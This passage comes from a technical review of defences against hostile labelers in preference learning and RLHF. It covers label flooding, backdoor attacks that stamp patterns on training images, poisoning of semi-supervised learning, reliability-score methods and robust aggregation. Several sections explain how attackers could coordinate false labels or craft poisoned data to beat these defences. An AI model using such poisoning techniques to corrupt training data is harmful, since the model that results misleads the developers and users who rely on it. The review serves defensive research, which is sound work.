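At the highest level of flooding, the hostile labeler supplied about 84% of all labels in both collections, so roughly four in five MNIST labels were false.

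The three comparison methods, all designed for honest mistakes, received the same labels as a single pool. DivideMix sets aside labels that look wrong and treats their items as unlabeled. SEAL retrains a network several times, each time replacing the labels with its average predictions from the previous round. PLC changes a label when the classifier confidently disagrees with it.

Under flooding, all three failed as the number of hostile labels grew, while the three-stage method stayed accurate even at the extreme. Dawson and Polikar used DivideMix in stage 3, so the difference between DivideMix alone and the full method must come from the first two stages. Without stage 3, their method still resisted the hostile labeler but kept more of the honest labelers' mistakes.

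With several hostile labelers, the three-stage method withstood larger hostile fractions than the other methods, but eventually failed too. Dawson and Polikar connect this failure with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority vote of a large group of independent voters is almost always right if each voter is right more often than wrong, and almost always wrong if each is wrong more often than right. They present all their results as trends rather than benchmark scores, and they mostly kept each method's recommended settings. Dawson (2023), in *A General Model for Noisy Labels in Machine Learning*, renamed the approach labeler-aware learning and said it keeps its full abilities under extreme and even adversarial noise. The 2021 results support this claim for flooding by one labeler, but not for large numbers of hostile labelers.

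The flooding test is also less demanding than it looks, because the comparison methods might well have handled it if each identifier's labels had been capped. On MNIST, a cap of 1,000 labels per identifier would cut the hostile share to 10% and leave about 83% of the pooled labels correct. Dawson and Polikar compared their method only with learners that ignore identities, so the flooding results are stronger evidence for using identities than for fitting separate models. The test with several hostile labelers is better evidence for separate models, since a cap would have made no difference there.

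In that test, however, the hostile labelers didn't coordinate. Dawson and Polikar print the answers of three hostile labelers to ten MNIST images. The three never all give the same false label, and on five images they give three different ones. Scattered votes can lose even when most of the models are hostile. If four honest models answer 4, and six hostile ones split three, two and one among other digits, 4 still wins. Six labelers who had agreed to answer 9 would have won. Pairwise comparisons have only one wrong answer, so hostile labelers who answer wrongly all agree, even without coordinating.

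For a developer using RLHF, this evidence is indirect. The experiments involved no human labelers, no comparisons between texts, and no reward model. Each image had one right answer, and the hostile labelers followed a fixed rule that was not adapted to the defence.

### Harm through shared items

Stage 1 confines false labels to the model of the labeler who gave them, because no model trains on another labeler's labels. But every model does train on the other labelers' items, without their labels. At the top of the MNIST flooding range, an honest labeler's model had 1,000 labelled images and 57,000 unlabelled ones, of which 49,000 came from the hostile labeler.

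Those 49,000 images were ordinary digits drawn at random, so if they affected the honest labelers' models at all, they probably helped. The simulated flooder chose the labels but not the images. A real flooder might send only sevens, or alter the images.

*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) tested a defence against altered images. Five labelers supplied both images and labels. Between one and three of them were hostile, and each hostile labeler provided 10% of the training data. In a backdoor attack, a hostile labeler stamped a visible pattern on all their images and gave them the same label, so that the finished model would output that label whenever the pattern appeared. The defence used only the first two stages. The table gives test accuracy with one hostile labeler.

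| | Pooled, clean images | Pooled, stamped images | Separate models, clean images | Separate models, stamped images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 9.8% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 87.3% | 12.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 93.5% | 0.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% |

The defence almost completely removed the backdoor. It was also more accurate than the pooled classifier on clean photographs and road signs, but the two used different networks and training methods, so this doesn't show that separating labelers improves accuracy.

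With three hostile labelers out of five, accuracy on stamped images was still about 94 to 96% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on the road signs. The two honest models could win the vote when they agreed, because the three attackers had chosen different target labels. Each hostile model had seen only one label, so it presumably gave that label to almost every image. If the attackers had all chosen the same target, they would probably have outvoted the honest models.

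Dawson and colleagues argue that sharing the images is harmless because an honest labeler's model is trained on the stamped images without the false label, and so learns to treat the pattern as noise. Their results support this for their own attack, which worked by pairing a pattern with a label.

It does not hold for images made to mislead a model that learns from its own predictions. Carlini showed that such images can steer those predictions so that the model gives a chosen test image a chosen false label, without the attacker supplying any labels. The crafted images made up only 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and accuracy on other images stayed the same. In a test of FixMatch on SVHN, the same semi-supervised method and image collection that Dawson and Polikar had used, the attack succeeded in seven of eight trials, whether FixMatch had 40 labelled images or 4,000. The more accurate semi-supervised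 methods were also more vulnerable, so the problem may get worse as methods improve.

If crafted images misled most of the honest models in the same way, the vote would return the false label, and the hostile labeler would have damaged estimates that used none of their labels. Nobody seems to have tried this against a set of per-labeler models. It may be harder than attacking one model, since the images would have to mislead several models trained on different labels. Still, Dawson and Polikar state containment only for labels.

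Two defences offer partial protection. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) presents one that cut the average success of backdoor attacks on semi-supervised learning from 84.7% to 1.8%. Carlini found that crafted images can be detected by how the model's predictions for them change during training. Both defences respond to known attacks, and a new attack might evade them.

Randomly assigning items from the developer's own collection is more dependable, because labelers who cannot supply or choose items cannot craft them. This is impossible when people write their own prompts, as they do with a chatbot, but the developer can then take the shared unlabelled items from another source. Limiting each labeler to an equal share of the pool is not enough, because each of ten labelers would still control 10% of it, a hundred times what Carlini's attack needed.

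### What separate models cost

Each honest labeler in Dawson and Polikar's experiments gave between 1,000 and 100,000 labels. Real labelers often give far fewer. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* points out that models which predict each labeler separately are under-determined for labelers with few labels, meaning many different models fit those labels equally well.

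These errors carry over into the merging step. At the top of the MNIST flooding range, each honest model learned from 1,000 labels and then labeled 58,000 images, so more than 98% of its labels were guesses about images its labeler had never judged. A crowd-labelling method receives these guesses in the same form as real labels, so it cannot distinguish between them.

An invented example with pairwise comparisons shows how weak estimates help an attacker. Nine models imitate honest labelers and make independent errors, while two more imitate hostile labelers and are always wrong. The table gives the chance that a majority vote of all eleven is right.

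| Accuracy of each honest model | Nine honest models alone | With two hostile models added |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 73% | 48% |

Two hostile votes out of eleven hardly matter when the honest models are good, but they make the result worse than a coin toss when the honest models are poor. The figures in the first column are also optimistic, because real models that share a design and a pool of unlabelled items tend to make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct.

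Fitting a separate model for each labeler also takes a lot of computing time. One run of FixMatch on CIFAR-10 took Carlini 20 hours on a graphics processor, with a network of only 1.4 million parameters. At that rate, ten thousand runs, one per labeler, would take 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single processor. The runs are independent, so a developer can spread them over many machines, as Dawson and Polikar note, but few would do this for full-sized language models. Work on personal reward models, which aims to give each person a chatbot suited to their tastes, has produced estimates that take much less computation.

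### Personal reward models

The cheapest personal reward models leave almost everything shared. A pretrained reward model turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises them. Fitting 4,096 weights to one person's fifteen comparisons would be hopeless. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead learn a few basic reward functions, R_1 to R_B, from everyone's comparisons and give each labeler i a small set of weights:

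r_i = w_i1 R_1 + w_i2 R_2 + … + w_iB R_B.

One basic function might reward detail and another brevity, but the functions come from training and may not have such clear meanings. For a new labeler, the developer keeps the basic functions fixed and fits only the weights.

The number of comparisons per person varied widely in their tests. They used 45 from each of 1,000 simulated labelers and 9 from each of 1,000 new ones. When real people chose between summaries of Reddit posts, they used 100 or 150 comparisons from each of 20 labelers to learn the basic functions, and 50 from each of 20 others. They had just under four per person on PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They still reported 71% accuracy on PRISM, against 62.5% for one reward model fitted to everyone, which would suggest that a few comparisons per person are enough.

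A bug in LoRe's published code undermines that result. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the code formatted chosen and rejected answers differently. Rejected answers had stray brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the formatting alone. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had affected the reported accuracies. In the replication, correcting the format cut accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model.

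Eldagla and colleagues then built a version that splits each labeler's weights into a shared part and a personal part. Setting the personal parts to zero shows how much they contribute. The table compares predictions of held-out choices on two artificial datasets and two real ones. Community Alignment is another large collection of people's choices between chatbot answers.

| Data | Comparisons per labeler | Effect of modelling labelers individually |
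|---|---|---|
| Simulated labelers with very different tastes | 240 | Accuracy rises from 52% to 91% |
| PRISM, with two opposite tastes added artificially | about 15 | Accuracy rises from 57% to 88% |
| PRISM, unaltered | about 15 | No reliable gain |
| Community Alignment | about 225 | No reliable gain |

Fitting personal weights did not improve predictions even for the 37 Community Alignment labelers with at least 250 comparisons each. For labelers who had taken no part in the main training, personal weights fitted to 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons never predicted better than the common weights, and with 5 they did slightly worse. The labelers may still have individual tastes that are too weak for these tests to detect or that the embedding doesn't capture.

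The tastes added to PRISM divided people into two groups with exactly opposite preferences, much like honest labelers and hostile ones who reverse every choice. The method detected this division from about fifteen comparisons per person. The signal was strong and artificial, but the result suggests that crude, consistent hostility may show up in short records. Ordinary differences between honest people did not show up even in long records, so the best available estimate of an honest labeler was the estimate for all labelers together, which a hostile labeler can distort.

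Accuracy on the real data was also low. The common weights predicted 63% of held-out choices on PRISM and about 67 to 70% on Community Alignment. People's choices are partly unpredictable, so these figures don't measure how often a model picks the better answer, but they suggest that voting among separately fitted reward models would perform more like the weak row of the earlier table than the strong one.

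### How sharing weakens containment

The way the training formula averages errors affects how far a hostile labeler can distort the shared reward functions, and through them everyone else's estimate. Bose and colleagues average the errors within each labeler's record before adding up the labelers, so every labeler has equal weight. Eldagla and colleagues average over all comparisons, so a labeler's weight grows with the number of comparisons they supply. If nine honest labelers give 1,000 comparisons each and a hostile one gives 9,000, the hostile labeler has a tenth of the total weight under the first formula and half under the second. Neither group designed its formula with attackers in mind.

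A richer personal model has the same weakness. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) adjusts the reward model's internal parameters for each person i by a product of two matrices, B W_i, where B is shared by everyone and W_i is specific to that person. Hostile comparisons distort the shared B as well as the hostile labeler's own W_i, so they affect everyone's model. Giving each person a separate B would confine the damage to the hostile labeler's model, but it would require fitting many more parameters to the same small set of comparisons from each person.

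A developer can keep most of the benefit of sharing by learning the shared part from labelers who have earned some trust, for instance by doing well on check items, and then freezing it. Everyone else's comparisons then affect only their own weights, so the containment argument applies to them again. Accuracy may fall only slightly. When Eldagla and colleagues trained on 140 Community Alignment labelers and tested on 60 others, the common weights beat the pretrained reward model by 2.9 percentage points, about the same improvement as for labelers in the training group. That test had no known hostile labelers, and a trusted group drawn from one country or profession might not represent the rest as well.

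The personal weights should also be allowed to be negative. LoRe requires them to be positive or zero, so with a single basic function it cannot represent someone who dislikes what others like. In that setting it scored 51% on the simulated labelers, close to chance, while the version that allowed negative weights scored 89%. A negative weight is also a simple warning sign, because it means the person's choices run against everyone else's. On Community Alignment, a model with one basic function gave a negative weight in only 13 of 1,000 fits to individual labelers, so a developer would have few such cases to check by hand.

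## Fitting one shared model with a reliability score for each labeler

If a personal reward model has only one basic reward function, the developer fits one reward model for everybody and a single number for each labeler. That number is a reliability score, which measures how closely the person's labels agree with the shared model. Estimating it takes far fewer labels than modelling a person's judgment in full, and ten thousand labelers add only ten thousand numbers to a model that may have billions. But as with personal reward models, every labeler's labels also train the shared part, which weakens containment.

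### Estimating the truth and the labelers together

The idea is older than online labeling. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records, where the true answer may be unknown. They gave each labeler a table of error rates. For a yes-or-no question, a labeler's table might show that they answer yes 90% of the time when the true answer is yes and 30% of the time when it is no.

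Dawid and Skene knew neither the true labels nor the contents of these tables, so they started by guessing the true labels. They filled in the tables by counting as if the guess were right, used the tables to work out which labels were most probable, and repeated both steps with the improved guess. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM.

A simpler version replaces each table with one number, p_i, the probability that labeler i is right. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) gives the two steps for yes-or-no questions. The first step sets p_i to the average, over the items labeler i labeled, of the current probability that their label is right. The second step multiplies the odds of the answer labeler i chose for each item by p_i/(1 − p_i).

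In an invented example, four labelers answer the same ten questions. A, B and C are honest, but each makes one mistake, each on a different question. D is hostile and always gives the false answer. The right answer gets three of the four votes on seven questions. On the other three, one honest labeler agrees with D and the vote is tied. The vote shares serve as the first guess at the probability that each answer is right, so the right answer starts at 0.75 on the seven questions and 0.50 on the three tied ones.

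A gave the right answer on all the clear questions and on two of the tied ones, so A's score becomes (7 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.50)/10 = 0.675. B and C get the same score. D's score is (7 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.50)/10 = 0.325.

An honest vote now multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.675/0.325, or about 2.08. A vote from D divides the odds of its answer by 2.08, so it counts as an equally strong vote for the other answer. On a clear question, all four votes favour the correct answer, giving odds of 2.08⁴, or 18.6 to 1. On a tied question, three votes favour it and one opposes it, giving odds of 2.08², or 4.3 to 1.

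| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, clear questions | 0.75 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| Probability of the right answer, tied questions | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Score of A, B and C | none | 0.675 | 0.85 |
| Score of D | none | 0.325 | 0.09 |

After one round, D's false answers help break the ties they caused. A labeler who guesses has a score of 0.5 and no effect on the odds.

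D still lowered the honest labelers' scores in the first round. A, B and C scored 0.675, but would have scored 0.87 if D had never taken part. Later rounds corrected this in this example. If the developer had trained a separate model for each labeler, D's labels would not have affected A's estimate.

### When the alternation finds the truth

Depending on the first guess, the rounds can settle on a solution that is not the best one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, address this by computing the starting tables from how three groups of labelers agree with one another. They prove that with enough labelers and items, a single round from this start gives every item its correct label with high probability. The theorem allows individual labelers to be hostile, but each group must on average be more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. Labelers'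 mistakes must also be independent once the truth is fixed, a condition that hostile labelers violate if they agree on their false answers beforehand.

The theorem can require a great many items. In the one-number version, the requirement grows with the inverse sixth power of how far the third most informative labeler's accuracy is from chance. If that labeler is right 60% of the time instead of 90%, the requirement is about 4,000 times as large, other things being equal.

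The method needs much less than this in practice. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 labelers whose accuracy on each of two categories ranged from 30% to 90%, so some did worse than chance. When each labeler judged about a fifth of the items, the method mislabeled 7.6% of all items, compared with 18.9% for a majority vote. It also beat the majority vote on all five real datasets they tried, cutting the error from 24% to 10% for bird species and from 27% to 16% for the relevance of web pages. Starting the method from the majority vote worked about as well as the special start.

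Gao and Zhou describe a case where the majority vote is better. Half the labelers are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. If only 100 items in 10,000 are rare, the experts on rare items look like guessers overall, so the method gives them almost no weight, and on rare items it follows people who are guessing. With 100 labelers, a majority vote would get over 99.9% of the rare items right. One score per labeler is too coarse when reliability depends on the subject, even if every labeler is honest.

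### A score that can become negative

Dawid and Skene's method estimates a labeler's reliability by comparing their labels with other people's labels for the same items. A shared reward model can work with less of this overlap because it gives similar answers similar scores, so one person's choice between two answers is also evidence about similar pairs that other people judged.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply this to simulated robots that learn from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, adds one number, α_k, to the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that labeler k prefers clip i to clip j is

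P = σ(α_k (R_i − R_j)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

R is the shared reward, and α_k is labeler k's reliability score. A score of 1 gives the ordinary formula, 0 describes a labeler who chooses at random, and −1 describes one who prefers whatever the others reject. Training fits R and all the α_k together.

The way a score moves during training follows from one derivative. Write d for R_i − R_j, and let y be 1 if the labeler preferred clip i and 0 if they preferred clip j. The training loss L is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. Its slope with respect to the product α_k d is σ(α_k d) − y, so by the chain rule

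∂L/∂α_k = (σ(α_k d) − y) d.

Training changes α_k by an amount proportional to (y − σ(α_k d)) d. Every score starts at 0.01, so σ(α_k d) starts close to one half. Suppose the shared reward correctly scores clip i two points above clip j.

| Labeler | Choice | Push on α_k |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | clip i | +0.99 |
| Reversed | clip j | −1.01 |
| Random | either, equally often | −0.01 on average |

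Honest labelers' scores rise, reversed labelers' scores fall below zero, and random labelers' scores stay where they are. For pairs two points apart, a score stops moving when the labeler chooses clip i as often as the formula predicts. A labeler who chooses clip i 88% of the time settles at a score of 1, one who chooses it 50% of the time at 0, and one who chooses it 12% of the time at −1.

If a labeler never contradicts the shared reward, fitting the model would raise their score without limit. Hosseini and colleagues therefore map the scores into the range from −1 to 1 and then divide them by the largest absolute score. They also weight each labeler's part of the loss by the absolute value of their score.

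The same derivative, taken with respect to d, shows how each label changes the shared reward. It pushes d by α_k (y − σ(α_k d)). A labeler with a score near zero hardly moves the reward, and one with a negative score moves it in the opposite direction to their label. However, the scores are right only if the shared reward is roughly right, and the shared reward depends on the scores.

### Tests with reversed and random labelers

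Hosseini and colleagues first simulated four labelers on three tasks: sweeping an object into a target, opening a door, and making a cheetah-like figure run. Three labelers were honest, and the fourth either reversed every preference or chose at random. No two labelers judged the same pair. Each result is an average over ten runs with different random seeds.

The researchers compared TriTrust-PBRL with three methods that ignore which labeler gave each label. PEBBLE trusts all comparisons equally. RIME discards comparisons that contradict the current reward model and reverses the most suspicious ones. MCP blends comparisons to dilute the bad ones. The researchers also trained a program on the true reward to show the best performance they could hope for.

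With a reversed labeler, TriTrust-PBRL came close to that best performance on the sweeping task, where PEBBLE failed to learn and the other two methods fell in between. It also kept a high success rate at opening doors and did best of the four at running, though not as well as the program trained on the true reward. The reversed labeler's score became negative on all three tasks. With a random labeler, TriTrust-PBRL's advantage was smaller. RIME did about as well for much of the sweeping task, and all the methods performed similarly at running.

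A fourth task, teaching a two-legged figure to walk, used five labelers and no competing methods. The table gives TriTrust-PBRL's final score out of 1,000 for different crowds and total numbers of comparisons.

| Honest | Random | Reversed | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 891 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 660 | 574 | 948 | 954 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 65 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
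| 2 | 2 | 1 | 197 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 74 | 56 | 188 | 24 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

With two reversed labelers out of five, the method failed at 1,000 comparisons and recovered fully at 5,000, or about 1,000 per labeler if they shared the work equally. Most people contribute far fewer to a public dataset. The fourth row had two honest labelers and one reversed labeler, yet performance collapsed between 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward model misdirected later data collection, since the figure produces new clips by acting on the current reward.

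This is direct evidence of protection against deliberate reversal, and few methods for language models have such evidence. But the hostile labelers all reversed every comparison, which is the easiest kind of attack to detect.

### The sign ambiguity

In the last row of the table, more comparisons made performance worse. That is what would happen if the method had learned the reward upside down, and the formula allows it to. Replace R with −R and every α_k with −α_k. Then

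(−α_k)((−R_i) − (−R_j)) = α_k (R_i − R_j),

so every recorded choice has exactly the same probability as before. No quantity of comparisons can tell a developer which solution is right. In one, most labelers are honest and a few are reversed. In the other, the few are honest and everyone else is reversed.

Other methods share this ambiguity. In the example with ten questions, a solution could reverse every answer, score D at 1.0 and the honest labelers at 0.1, and fit the votes just as well. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) links jointly estimating rewards and labelers' reliability to matrix sensing, which means recovering a matrix from indirect measurements. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each labeler's row of the matrix is their score times the same list of weights. Multiplying both the scores and the weights by −1 leaves the matrix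 unchanged.

The likelihood does not determine the sign, so a method needs a further assumption to fix it. Gao and Zhou average the labelers' scores and reverse the whole solution if the average is one half or less. TriTrust-PBRL starts all the scores at the same positive value, 0.01, so the reward model first learns whatever most of the comparisons favour. Hosseini and colleagues say the method stays robust when reliable labelers are the majority. But 0.01 is so close to zero that a run could settle on the wrong solution even with an honest majority, if the untrained reward happened to rank clips backwards and the scores moved faster than the reward. Check items could settle the sign without relying on a majority.

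Starting this way also makes flooding dangerous again. The loss in TriTrust-PBRL adds up all comparisons, so labelers who give more of them have more influence. Suppose three honest labelers give 1,000 comparisons each and a hostile one who reverses every label gives 9,000. Three quarters of the comparisons are then false, and the reward model will probably learn the reversed ranking first. If so, the hostile labeler's score rises, the honest labelers' scores turn negative, and the method reverses their labels to match, leaving the shared reward and all four scores corrupted. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this case, since their reversed labeler gave only a quarter of the comparisons.

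Capping the number of comparisons from each labeler, or weighting labelers equally, restores a vote of three to one. A method that scores each comparison separately can't use either fix. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own weight and assumes that most comparisons are reliable. A labeler who submits enough bad comparisons can make that assumption false even when most labelers are honest.

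### Overlap between labelers

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the comparisons determine the rewards and scores except for the sign, the scale, and a constant added to every reward. Their normalisation fixes the scale.

The first condition is that a chain of comparisons links every clip to every other. The second is that all the labelers are connected, directly or through others. Two labelers are directly connected if they both judged at least one pair of clips whose true rewards differ. Labelers with a score of exactly zero do not count for either condition.

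To see why the second condition matters, suppose labeler 1 judges only clips A and B, and labeler 2 judges only clips C and D. Swapping the rewards of C and D and reversing the sign of labeler 2's score leaves every probability the same. Each unconnected labeler's score therefore has its own sign ambiguity, which an honest majority among the other labelers does not resolve.

No two labelers in the experiments judged the same clips, so the theorem does not cover those results, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge. The method probably worked because the reward model was a neural network and all the labelers saw similar clips. A network cannot easily reverse its ranking for one labeler's clips while keeping it for nearly identical clips judged by someone else. This safeguard can fail if labelers see different kinds of material. If one person judges all the Icelandic answers and reverses every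 choice, the network can learn a reversed reward for Icelandic and give that person a high reliability score.

A developer can create enough overlap between labelers with little extra work. The theorem requires only one shared comparison per link because it assumes the choice probabilities are known exactly, but in practice each labeler gives only one answer to each comparison. Suppose honest labelers choose the better answer 85% of the time and reversed ones choose it 15% of the time. Two honest labelers then agree on about 75% of the comparisons they share, while an honest and a reversed labeler agree on about 25%. If two honest labelers share twenty comparisons, they have less than a 2% chance of agreeing on ten or fewer. Twenty comparisons are a tenth of the work for someone who gives 200 labels. The shared comparisons should look like all the others, or hostile labelers will answer only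 those honestly.

### Language models trained on real disagreement

Two recent methods use reliability scores when training language models. Both can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's reward measures how much more probable training has made that answer.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give labeler k a score η_k, the probability that a label from this person matches the true preference. If the current model assigns probability p to the recorded choice, the probability that the label is correct is

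w = p η_k / (p η_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)).

When p is 0.2, w is 0.69 for a labeler with a score of 0.9, 0.20 for one with 0.5 and 0.03 for one with 0.1. Training then counts the label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w. The new η_k is the average of w over the labeler's labels, or in practice a running average that changes a little with each batch.

Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, using the identifiers of its 227 labelers. They evaluated the trained models with AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model judges each answer against one from a reference model. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 41.1% for Llama-3-8B, up from 36.7% with ordinary DPO, and 31.8% for Mistral-7B, up from 28.8%.

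*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses Dawid and Skene's tables with three possible answers: the first response, the second, or a tie. Its method, RGPO, infers the most probable true preference for each pair, drops the pairs it infers to be ties, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable labelers agree. On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most other results also improved, but Qwen2.5-7B trained with DPO fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on one harder benchmark.

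Neither group added hostile labelers to MultiPref, and nobody knows whether it already contains any. The gains show that the methods handle ordinary disagreement and carelessness better, but they are not evidence that the methods would withstand an attack.

The gains may not depend on knowing who gave each label. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues had no labeler identities and treated all the data as the work of one labeler, yet the win rate of Mistral-7B with DPO rose by seven points, a larger gain than on MultiPref. They did not run MultiPref with the identities removed, so the contribution of the individual scores is unknown. Huang and colleagues also improved results on HelpSteer2, a dataset without identifiers, by treating each position in the list of labels as a separate labeler. On MultiPref, however, their method performed worse without the reliability estimation, which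 suggests that the scores help with honest disagreement.

Cao and colleagues came closest to testing an attack in a separate experiment with one or two simulated labelers, whose labels they corrupted by known amounts. The estimated scores closely followed the true ones. The experiment measured the accuracy of the scores, not the behaviour of a finished chatbot, and one corrupted labeler alongside one ordinary one is very different from a hostile group in a crowd.

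A low score is weak evidence of hostility. Huang and colleagues found that the labelers with very low scores on MultiPref were mostly people who had given only a few labels. Banning everyone below a threshold would mainly remove newcomers, and reversing their labels could record honest dissenters as preferring the response they rejected.

### How early errors spread

All these methods begin by trusting the labelers about equally. Dawid and Skene's procedure often starts from a majority vote. In TriTrust-PBRL, the scores start equal, so dividing them by the largest makes them all 1, and the first update is the same as training on pooled labels. When RE-PO is used with DPO, no answer has become more or less probable at the start of training, so RE-PO's formula gives p = 0.5 for every comparison and w equals the starting score, which was 0.9 for everyone in the main experiments. Until the scores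 separate, hostile labels have nearly as much influence as they would if the labels were pooled.

Whether the shared model recovers depends on how strongly later labels can correct it. The table compares the pull on the difference in reward of a single label from a labeler with a score of 0.9, when that label contradicts the current model by a given number of points.

| Points against the recorded choice | Pull in ordinary DPO | Pull in RE-PO |
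|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 6 | almost 1.00 | 0.02 |

If the model is right, a false label that flatly contradicts it has almost no effect. But if hostile labels have already taught the model something false, the method gives little weight to honest labels that contradict it. The honest labelers' scores then fall, which weakens their later labels as well. Cao and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers each labeler's true reliability from any starting score, but the proof assumes that the model already matches the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat false labels as reliable.

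*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit. It assumes that each of M sources departs from the ideal choice probabilities by a total of at most ω over K rounds of learning. No method can then guarantee a total loss of reward below the order of √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger, and the paper's own method comes close to this. Pooling the labels and treating them as correct can lose as much as ω√K. With 10,000 rounds and an ω of 50, the limit is about 50, while pooling can lose about 5,000, ignoring constants. Weighting the labels can therefore stop small errors from growing into large losses. But a labeler who reverses every clear preference departs from the ideal by a fixed amount in each round, so ω grows with K and the guarantee becomes useless. The limit also covers cases where every source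 errs at once, so better protection may be possible when most sources are honest.

A developer can reduce the early damage by giving each labeler the same total weight and by estimating the scores before training the shared model, using the comparisons that labelers have in common. Retraining from several random starts would show whether the signs of the scores are stable. To measure containment directly, the developer can remove one labeler's comparisons, refit everything, and see how far the other labelers' scores move. Repeating this for ten thousand people would take too much computation, so it makes sense to start with the few who supplied the most labels.

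## Combining the estimates so that no labeler moves the result far

However the developer fits the labelers' estimates, the damage to the finished model also depends on the rule that combines them. Suppose a reward model has a weight for how polite an answer is, and four honest labelers' estimates of this weight are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If a hostile fifth labeler reports 10, the mean is 2.2, more than five times the highest honest estimate. If they report x, the mean is (1 + x)/5, so they can produce any mean they like. For example, reporting −16 gives a mean of −3.

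The median is the middle number once the five are in order. It is 0.3 if the fifth labeler reports 10 and 0.2 if they report −10. If they report a number between 0.2 and 0.3, that number is the median, and the fifth labeler cannot move the result outside this range with any report.

Flooding doesn't help either, because the hostile estimate is still one number out of five, no matter how many labels it is based on. But a developer can accidentally undo this protection by following the standard statistical practice of giving more weight to estimates based on more data. If the honest labelers gave 1,000 labels each and the hostile one gave 9,000, a median weighted by label counts would be 10, the hostile labeler's estimate. Equal weights lose some precision when honest labelers contribute very different numbers of labels, but that loss is usually small by comparison.

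Hostile labelers can move a median further when the honest ones disagree more. If 20 labelers out of 100 are hostile and all report huge numbers, the median moves from the middle of the honest estimates to a point above 62.5% of them. If the honest estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the median shifts by about 0.06. With 45 hostile labelers it shifts by about 0.27, and with 50 they can put it wherever they like.

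### An exaggeration that ruins a sum

Rewards usually depend on many features, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one labeler can exaggerate a feature that matters to nobody and so defeat a rule that adds up rewards. In a version of their construction with eleven labelers, each answer has three features. Ten labelers care only about the first, labeler 1 cares only about the second, and nobody cares about the third.

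| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (0.990, 0, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0.995) |
| Ten honest labelers, weights (1, 0, 0), total | 9.90 | 0 |
| Labeler 1, true weights (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Labeler 1, reported weights (0, 0, 10) | 0 | 9.95 |
| Total of the reports | 9.90 | 9.95 |
| True total | 9.90 | 0.10 |

No honest report contradicts the false claim about the third feature, so answer b wins, which loses 99% of the achievable reward. Shrinking b's second feature further brings the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

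Taking the median of each weight separately stops the attack. The medians are 1, 0 and 0, so answer a scores 0.99 and answer b scores 0. Ten of the eleven labelers give the third feature a weight of zero, so its median stays at zero however large a weight the eleventh reports. The same rule would also ignore a sincere concern that fewer than half of the labelers share.

Labelers still have an incentive to misreport when their labels are pooled. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, treats labelers as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. It notes that ordinary RLHF can behave like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to how many rivals a voter ranks below it. Under that rule, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

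### What it would cost to remove every reason to lie

A method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a better result for themselves by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof form of RLHF loses at least (k − 1)/k of the achievable welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of labelers and welfare is their average reward. With ten labelers, the worst-case loss is at least 90%, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

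The proof treats training as an election in which labelers are the voters and possible answers are the candidates. Each answer has its own feature, so a labeler can value it independently of the others. Every labeler gives their favourite answer a reward of 1, their second choice slightly less than 1, and all other answers almost 0. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, then implies that either one fixed voter always gets their favourite or at most two candidates can ever win.

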